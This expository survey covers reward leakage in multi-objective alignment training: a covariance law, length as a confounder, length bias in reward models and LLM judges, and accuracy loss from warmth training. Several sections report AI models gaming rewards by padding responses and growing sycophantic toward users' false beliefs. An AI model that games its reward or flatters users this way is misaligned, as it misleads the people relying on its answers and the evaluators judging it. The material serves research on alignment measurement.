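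The drop for verbosity, from 0.26 to 0.06, is harder to explain. *HelpSteer2* attributes it to annotators who were less swayed by wordiness. That may be right, but much else changed between the datasets. Responses became three times as long, prompts much shorter, and at least three people rated each response instead of one. The researchers also generated some responses with randomly chosen attribute settings, which would weaken any usual link between wordiness and quality. Annotators also agreed less about verbosity, complexity and coherence than about helpfulness, and random disagreement pulls correlations toward zero.

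The cause of a correlation matters for steering because a reward model learns from the labels regardless of what produced them. If raters mistake assertiveness for accuracy, the trained policy may become more assertive without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2 13B, which had been trained extensively on human preferences. It was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality, though the models also differed in many other ways.

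### The covariance law

A short derivation shows how training on one reward affects another. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the current policy gives response y. Two reward models give each response the scores rᵢ(y) and rⱼ(y). Training on reward i should make responses with high rᵢ more likely while keeping the new policy close to the current one. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

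The new policy that best trades reward against divergence is

q(y) = π(y) · exp(η rᵢ(y)) / Z

Here η sets the size of the step, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, which is known as tilting the distribution. For a small step, exp(η rᵢ) is close to 1 + η rᵢ, so

q(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + η (rᵢ(y) − r̄ᵢ)]

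where r̄ᵢ is the average of rᵢ under the current policy. Responses with above-average rᵢ gain probability and the others lose it. To find the effect on reward j, multiply both sides by rⱼ(y) and add up over all responses:

change in the average of rⱼ ≈ η · average of [rⱼ(y) · (rᵢ(y) − r̄ᵢ)] = η · Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The average on the right is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. The average rⱼ rises along with the average rᵢ if responses with high rᵢ also tend to have high rⱼ, and falls if they tend to have low rⱼ.

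Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove a general version of this result, in which the policy maximizes any combined score and the covariance is averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum of rewards, it becomes

change in the average of rⱼ ≈ η · [v₁ Cov(rⱼ, r₁) + v₂ Cov(rⱼ, r₂) + … + vₖ Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)]

Setting an attribute's weight to zero therefore does not hold it constant, because the other terms remain in its sum. The attribute stays constant only if those terms are all zero or cancel out.

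The law also gives the rate of leakage. Reward i changes by η times its variance, so reward j changes by Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Var(rᵢ) for each point that reward i gains. This ratio is the slope of the linear regression of rⱼ on rᵢ. When both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the slope equals their correlation.

### Why pooled correlations can mislead

The covariance in the law compares different responses to the same prompt. The HelpSteer correlations pool responses to thousands of prompts, and so include differences between the prompts. An invented example with two questions shows how far apart the two can be:

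| Question | Response | Correctness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 3 | 4 |
| Easy | B | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | C | 0 | 1 |
| Hard | D | 1 | 0 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between correctness and simplicity is 0.8, because the easy question gets answers that are both simpler and more often correct. But for each question, the more correct response is less simple. Training on correctness makes B and D more likely and reduces simplicity, because the policy cannot raise its reward by getting easier questions.

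Averaging ratings can make attributes seem more strongly correlated. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), users' ratings of how well a model understood them had a correlation of 0.669 with overall satisfaction across 776 conversations. The correlation between the seven models' average ratings was 0.949. A leaderboard of model averages would make the two attributes look almost identical, although they often differ within single conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) averages each participant's ratings before correlating them, and finds strong correlations among fluency, factuality and helpfulness. These may be partly due to participants who rate everything generously.

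The law's covariance is also specific to a particular policy. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the preferred responses in HelpSteer, had it answer 400 new prompts, and scored the answers with a reward model. Correlations with helpfulness were 0.98 for correctness, 0.91 for coherence, 0.10 for complexity and −0.16 for verbosity, whereas the verbosity correlation in the human labels was +0.26. Both the responses and the scorer had changed, so either could explain the difference. The study also had only one response per prompt, so these are not quite the correlations the law requires.

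Tsoi and Dönmez then tested whether such correlations predict the results of training. They trained models on helpfulness plus a second attribute, with several relative weights for the two. When the second attribute was correctness or coherence, both scores rose at every setting. When it was complexity, both rose at only two of five settings. When it was verbosity, the verbosity score rose at every setting, but helpfulness rose only at the one that gave verbosity the least weight. The pattern fits the correlations well, although each result comes from a single training run.

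The same method failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4. Helpfulness had correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, yet training on helpfulness and any one of these lowered the second score at every setting. Unlike the original model, the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words in some cases. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition during generation, the answers became less than half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They could not tell whether the answers had improved or the reward model scored repetition harshly. In either case, the correlations measured on the original model's answers no longer held for the trained models' answers.

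Covariance can change even when training goes as planned. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a model trained to write code using two rewards, one for code that runs and one for code that passes its tests. The share of code that ran leveled off while the pass rate rose from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the correlation between the rewards generally rose too. Code has to run before it can pass, so the two rewards overlap more as passing becomes common. For example, if 90% of programs run, the correlation would be 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.36 and 0.36 at a pass rate of 0.54.

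Covariance also shrinks as a policy settles on one kind of answer, because little variation remains for training to select from. If there are only two possible answers and one has probability p, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p). Lu and Jiang saw this shrinkage when they trained a model on grade-school math. Accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then leveled off. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterward.

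### The cost of holding a correlated attribute still

If training on one reward also moves a second, a negative weight on the second can cancel that movement. The following example, which is derived from the covariance law and is not a published result, suggests that this correction sacrifices little at moderate correlations and a great deal at high ones.

Suppose that, for one prompt, two rewards have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution under the current policy. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Tilting this distribution with weights v₁ and v₂ (with the step size folded into the weights) moves the averages by

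shift in r₁ = v₁ + ρv₂

shift in r₂ = ρv₁ + v₂

For Gaussian rewards these shifts are exact at any strength. The divergence from the original policy is also simple:

KL divergence = ½ · (v₁ · shift in r₁ + v₂ · shift in r₂)

If two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, weights of (1, 0) raise the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, at a divergence of 0.5. Weights of (4/3, −2/3) move only the first reward, which rises by 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, while the second changes by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. The divergence is then 0.67, a third more than before.

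In general, holding the second reward still multiplies the divergence by 1 / (1 − ρ²) for the same gain in the first. The correlations from HelpSteer2 can stand in for ρ, with the caution that they are pooled over prompts:

| Attribute held still while helpfulness rises by 1 | ρ | Weights on helpfulness and on that attribute | Divergence compared with not holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 1.00, −0.06 | 1.00 times |
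| Complexity | 0.181 | 1.03, −0.19 | 1.03 times |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 1.33, −0.66 | 1.33 times |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 9.03, −8.51 | 9.03 times |

At a correlation of 0.943, the original policy writes very few responses that are much better on one attribute and no better on the other. The part of the first reward that the second does not predict has a standard deviation of 0.33. Raising the first reward by 1 while holding the second fixed therefore means a shift of three standard deviations, and only about one in 750 of the original responses exceeds its predicted first reward by that much. Few people would want more helpfulness with no gain in correctness, but the same calculation applies to pairs that a developer does want to separate, such as accuracy and assertiveness.

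The large weights also make the correction sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If a developer sets the weights for a correlation of 0.943 when the true value is 0.90, the second reward falls by 0.39 standard deviations instead of staying constant, and the first rises by 1.37 instead of 1. An error of the same size at a correlation of 0.5 would move the second reward by only about 0.06.

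Such errors are likely because highly correlated attributes are hard to tell apart in preference data. To learn how much each of two attributes matters to raters, a reward model needs pairs in which one response is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the share of such pairs for Gaussian attributes as ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half of all pairs at zero correlation and about 14% at a correlation of 0.9. With so few informative pairs, a few unusual ones can change the estimated weights considerably. Training a reward model to give less correlated scores is one way to address this problem.

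A steering method can also fail to separate attributes that are only moderately correlated. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) steers a model by putting the desired rewards in the prompt, and tests two pairs of rewards with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35. By the formula above, holding one reward fixed should require only about 1.6 and 1.1 times the divergence, respectively. But users could not trade one reward for the other in any clear way. The paper suggests that the model had learned the correlation from its training examples and mostly followed one reward while ignoring the other.

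### What happens when a model trains on several rewards

Lu and Jiang tested whether a better way of combining rewards would keep one from falling while others rise. They compared nine existing methods. Five combine the rewards into one number, and the simplest of these ("Linear") weights all rewards equally. The other four combine the gradients, the parameter changes that would most increase each reward.

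The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and three rewards that a program can check:

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference.
- Clarity is 1 if the response marks its final answer and shows its work in steps.
- Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all responses so far in training. The standard becomes stricter as responses shorten.

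They define interference as a drop in one reward from its peak, by more than both the noise and 15% of its range, while another reward keeps improving. Leakage is usually measured by comparing the changed model with the unchanged one instead. Accuracy was also one of the requested attributes, with its own weight.

Lu and Jiang did 30 training runs on three small models, using the nine methods and one of their own, COVER, which raises the weight of a reward when its covariance gets too low. Interference affected accuracy in 19 of the 30 runs. Switching to GRPO, a common training algorithm that limits the size of each update, did not help, with 21 of 30 runs affected.

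Accuracy might have fallen simply because this kind of training is unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone:

| Training rewards | Final accuracy | Fall in accuracy from its peak | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
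| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Final accuracy was 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward and 0.359 in joint training, so adding the other rewards lowered it by about 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell somewhat from its peak even when it was the only reward, but less than half as far as in joint training. The jointly trained model was still far more accurate than the untrained one, which scored 0.020.

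The single-reward runs also clearly show leakage into attributes that had no weight. Training on accuracy raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, probably because both rewards require a marked final answer. Training on clarity first raised accuracy to about 0.48, presumably as the model learned to mark its answers, but accuracy then fell to 0.13 while clarity stayed high. A correlation measured at the start of training would have predicted the rise but not the fall.

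#### Differences between models

Whether interference occurred depended much more on the model than on the method. It occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, but on Qwen3-1.7B it occurred only with the equal-weights method. The same was true of larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B, but on Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 along with the other rewards. By the end, the two larger models that lost accuracy gave responses of about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B's were about 650 tokens, which may have given it enough space to work through the problems.

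Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical explanation for these differences. They show that progress on the combined score can stall if the model gives the best response a very low probability, or if the updates for different tokens cancel each other. However, calculating the necessary quantities for real language models takes too much computation, so nobody has checked whether they differ between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as the explanation predicts.

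The gradients of the three math rewards mostly pointed in slightly similar or unrelated directions throughout training, even in the models that lost accuracy. Checking for gradients that point in opposite directions, a common warning sign in research on training with several goals, would therefore not have helped here.

#### Declines that the covariance did not predict

The covariance law had mixed success as a warning sign. It worked on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Lu and Jiang trained a model on instruction following, conciseness and a stand-in for helpfulness that counts words up to 150. The helpfulness score had the smallest covariance with the combined score, and the covariance was negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19. The conflict was partly built in, because the helpfulness score favored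 longer responses and the conciseness score favored shorter ones.

The sign of the covariance missed three other declines:

| Task and reward | Change under equal weights | Share of prompts with negative covariance |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 0.50 at its peak to 0.36 | below 1% |
| MBPP (short Python programs), share passing the tests | 0.57 to 0.42 | 0.0% |
| XSum (news summaries), coverage of the reference summary | 0.24 to 0.05 | 1.9% |

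In all three cases the average covariance was positive, so the law predicted improvement. The responses also became much shorter. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and summaries from 44 to about 4.

Lu and Jiang explain the misses by pointing out that the law describes only a single small update. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since many small steps with positive covariance should still add up to a rise. Another possible reason is that the law lets the probability of each response change independently. In a real model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that favors short programs for one prompt can also produce short programs for prompts where they fail. Lu and Jiang also measured covariance on the training prompts but performance on separate test prompts, which may have contributed to the misses. A negative covariance is good reason to expect a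 decline, but developers still need to test the attribute during training when the covariance is positive.

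## Response length as a shared confounder

Two attribute scores can be correlated because both depend on a third property of the response. Length is the best-documented example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a policy to earn reward without improving.

A simple causal diagram needs three arrows, each meaning that a change on the left causes a change on the right:

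- content → length
- content → scores for helpfulness, completeness and correctness
- length → scores for helpfulness, completeness and correctness

The first arrow exists because an answer that covers more takes more words. The second is what the scores are supposed to measure. The third is length bias, where a rater or reward model gives credit for length itself, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough.

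Suppose a developer trains a policy on the helpfulness score alone. The policy can raise that score by improving the content or by adding words, and training favors whichever is easier. Extra words also raise the scores for completeness and correctness, even if the answer is no more complete or correct. Training on either of those scores would also lengthen the responses.

Papers describe response length as both a confounder and a mediator. It confounds the correlation between two scores because it is a common cause of both, and it mediates the effect of steering on a single score because steering changes length, which changes the score.

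### A correlation with length held fixed

Imagine six responses to one prompt:

| Response | Words | Helpfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 300 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 300 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between helpfulness and completeness is 0.80 across all six responses, but only 0.50 among the three short responses and 0.50 among the three long ones. The overall correlation is higher because the long responses score two points more on both attributes.

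With many different lengths, the usual tool is the partial correlation. If r is the correlation between two scores, and a and b are their correlations with length, then

correlation with length held fixed = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here a and b are both 0.77, and the formula gives (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50 again.

If the policy gives all six responses equal probability, the covariance law predicts that for each point a small training step adds to helpfulness, completeness rises by 0.8 points and the average response grows by 60 words. If the policy could write only 100-word responses, completeness would rise by 0.5 points and length would stay the same.

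The drop from 0.80 to 0.50 does not measure bias, because D, E and F may have earned their higher scores by covering more. Holding length fixed would then hide a real difference in content. The remaining 0.50 may have another shared cause, such as a confident tone.

### Early evidence from reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer responses. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three datasets of preferred and rejected responses. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, one when instructed to be more helpful and the other when instructed to be less helpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy with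 PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Gains within bins cannot come from a shift toward longer bins, so their weighted average estimates the gain from everything except length:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
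| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The figures for WebGPT and Stack are rough because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack may have the highest share partly because its responses were already close to the length limit.

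Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, with L set between 120 and 250. Language models acting as annotators preferred policies trained on this reward to the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned rewards had almost the same win rates, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

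A preference for length among the annotators could explain only part of the result. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the original model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT and RLCD, these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policies. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the policy produced longer responses by adding description.

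#### Why balancing the data did not always help

The preference data favored long responses only slightly, but the reward models favored them strongly. To correct this, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. The correlations below compare eight responses to the same prompt:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
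| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward-length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward-length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Balancing worked on Stack. The new policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any training, and the annotators preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model that was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

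To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between each reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair during training. For most pairs, the scores were nearly equal. When the gap was large, the longer response usually scored higher, whether the model was right or wrong. A small number of easy pairs may therefore teach length bias even when the dataset is balanced overall. Stack probably had other features that were easy to learn.

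*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found weaker correlations between reward and length, from 0.18 to 0.39, across three models on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. PPO lengthened Alpaca's responses by 34%, LLaMA's by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%. Alpaca had the lowest correlation and BLOOMZ the highest, so the correlation was a poor guide to how much PPO would lengthen a model's responses.

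On a summarization task, Shen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the average summary grew from 51 to 220 tokens. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. Evidence like this led to many methods for removing the effect of length from rewards, including one by Shen's group.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

Some of these corrections have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one:

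| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, favored shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer became wordier.

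Leakage into length can therefore go in either direction. Training against DeBERTa would probably lengthen responses, while training against one of the newer models could shorten them, perhaps by cutting useful explanation. These are predictions, because the experiment tested how reward models rank finished answers, not what policies learn from those models. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect awkward or mistaken additions.

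The reversal may not extend to all tasks. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a wider range of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards still correlated positively with length (0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). However, those figures pool different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate responses to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models.

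#### Correlation with length and the effect of length

If longer responses are also better, a reward model can score them higher without responding to length. To estimate the effect of length itself, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) asks GPT-4o to make responses longer or shorter while changing nothing else. Rewriting also tends to change other things, such as typos, so *RATE* has GPT-4o rewrite each result back to the original response's length category and compares the two rewrites. Both contain GPT-4o's incidental changes, which should cancel out.

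For the reward models they tested, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. They concluded that apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. However, the method assumes that the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is plausible for typos but less so for content, since lengthening a response tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove information.

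The same tests suggested that one reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed and might have started to penalize complexity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about this wider problem, in which correcting one bias redirects training toward another feature.

#### Language models as judges

Judges also differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of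 only six verdicts, so Claude's preference for short answers is uncertain.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They report that length bias has nearly disappeared, with correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for every judge. These values are suspiciously small, because with about 2,400 comparisons, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction even for a judge with no length bias. They also differ greatly from Soumik's results for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested. A developer who uses a judge to measure leakage should therefore test that judge for length bias.

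### Length-controlled evaluation

AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, shows how much a judge's length bias can distort an evaluation. It has 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own normal responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

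They then estimated what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. The method is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing):

log-odds of a win = model term + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term represents the judge's general preference for the tested model over the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to the difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts only slightly more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

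After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for each instruction, and average the results. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model term is −0.2, the instruction term is zero, φ is 1, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.76. The log-odds are −0.2 + 0.76 = 0.56, so the predicted win rate is 64%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate is 45%.

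The correction narrowed the baseline model's range across the concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

#### What the correction cannot do

The regression estimates how the judge's verdicts vary with length, but it cannot tell why. If a model's longer responses win because they contain more useful information, the length term can absorb that advantage too. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the corrected win rates with human choices. They gave GPT-4 three different prompts and compared its responses with its ordinary ones:

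| Prompt | Humans | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was closer to the human raters in all three cases. This is consistent with the improved correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns the ranking of different models. In Hu and colleagues' test, a single model wrote all the responses, so most differences in quality coincided with differences in length, and the regression attributed them to length. The human votes may also contain length bias, but a length-controlled win rate does not estimate which response people would choose.

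When a model's responses are nearly always longer than the baseline's, few pairs are of equal length, so the length-corrected result depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve. The correction can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker responses to a few characters, its win rate was 3.7% under the ordinary measure but 25.9% with length control. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

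The correction also leaves other biases in place. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting to the same content in plain prose. *CoLD* (2025) attributes part of the length bias in reward models for mathematical reasoning to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions, which a token count does not fully capture. Length control adjusts only the evaluation, so a study of leakage still has to report how much longer the steered responses became.

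### How much of the extra length is useful

The main objection to removing length from a reward is that length partly reflects a response's content, so the reward would measure quality less accurately.

Hu and colleagues tested this by separating length from information. A GPT-4 response repeated to three times its length lost to the original more often than it won. Responses padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Genuinely more detailed responses beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. All ten reward models they tested ranked these in the same order, with average scores of 4.1 for detailed responses, 3.2 for ordinary ones and 1.2 for concise ones. The judges in Soumik's study, including those that favored padding, chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

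These results partly support the objection. They show that judges and reward models respond to more than word count, but not that they give each added sentence the right amount of credit. Soumik's padded pairs show that several judges give too much credit. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

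Comparing responses at matched lengths gives a rough idea of how much improvement remains once length is controlled for. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges and compared each response with a reference from its own range. They evaluated three Tülu 2 models this way before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. DPO had lengthened the responses by 39% to 45%. Length-regularized versions of DPO now exist.

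| Model size | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain in win rate, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained, far more than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. The first figure is based on a judge's win rate and the second on a reward model's score, and they come from different models and data. Still, they suggest that the contribution of length varies too much for one correction to suit every case.

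The balancing experiments support the same conclusion. On Stack, removing the length preference made the reward model less accurate on the original preference labels, but the policy trained on it wrote shorter responses that the annotators liked better. The labels had evidently favored some unnecessary length. On WebGPT, the reward model had learned little besides length, so removing the correlation left nothing useful. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested sometimes overcorrected, rejecting a correct answer because it was wordy.

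A solution to a math problem can become longer without becoming more or less correct. In answers to open-ended requests, whether a sentence is content or padding depends on what the user needs. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer with hundreds of words about context and the nuances of language, while human raters chose a much shorter one.

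## How training for warmth, humor or persona affects accuracy and safety

Developers can make a chatbot friendlier by training it on friendly responses or by asking for friendliness in the system prompt. Both methods are meant to change the chatbot's tone without changing the facts in its answers, but in several experiments accuracy fell as warmth rose. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth and how much from the training itself.

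### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to respond more warmly: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They sampled 1,617 conversations, spread evenly over six kinds of request, from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They included refusals as one of the six kinds so that the training would not teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 responses in those conversations in a warmer style.

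An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to keep every factual detail, leave code and quotations unchanged and add little length. It also had to express empathy, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a close friend. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that the content was preserved, so some errors may have entered the training data unnoticed. Because the instructions combine friendliness with validation and reassurance, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

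The researchers tested each model after two passes through the training data, when its warmth had mostly leveled off. GPT-4o graded the models' free-form answers, and human annotators checked a sample of the grades.

| Test | Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA: medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
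| Disinfo: conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Their abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than any of these averages and probably refer to particular models and conditions. In one example, a user asks whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat. The warm Llama 3.1 70B replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many of these foods sometimes do.

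#### Emotional users and false beliefs

The researchers also added personal statements to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
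| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion, and the results for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from those for plain questions. The original models also made more errors when users stated a false belief, so the 11 points are in addition to the models' existing sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

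The user's false belief added about 4 points to a gap of about 7. More than half of the leakage into accuracy therefore occurred without a stated belief for the model to agree with. Some TruthfulQA and Disinfo questions hint at a false answer, but errors also rose by 4.9 points on ordinary trivia questions, which do not.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training data contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These scores suggest that most of the warm models still had the knowledge they needed. However, multiple-choice questions leave little room for tone, so the format may also have kept MMLU scores from falling. The warm models also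 refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Response length explained very little of the effect of warmth on errors. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter responses contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations after GPT-4o had rewritten them in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy, at least in larger models.

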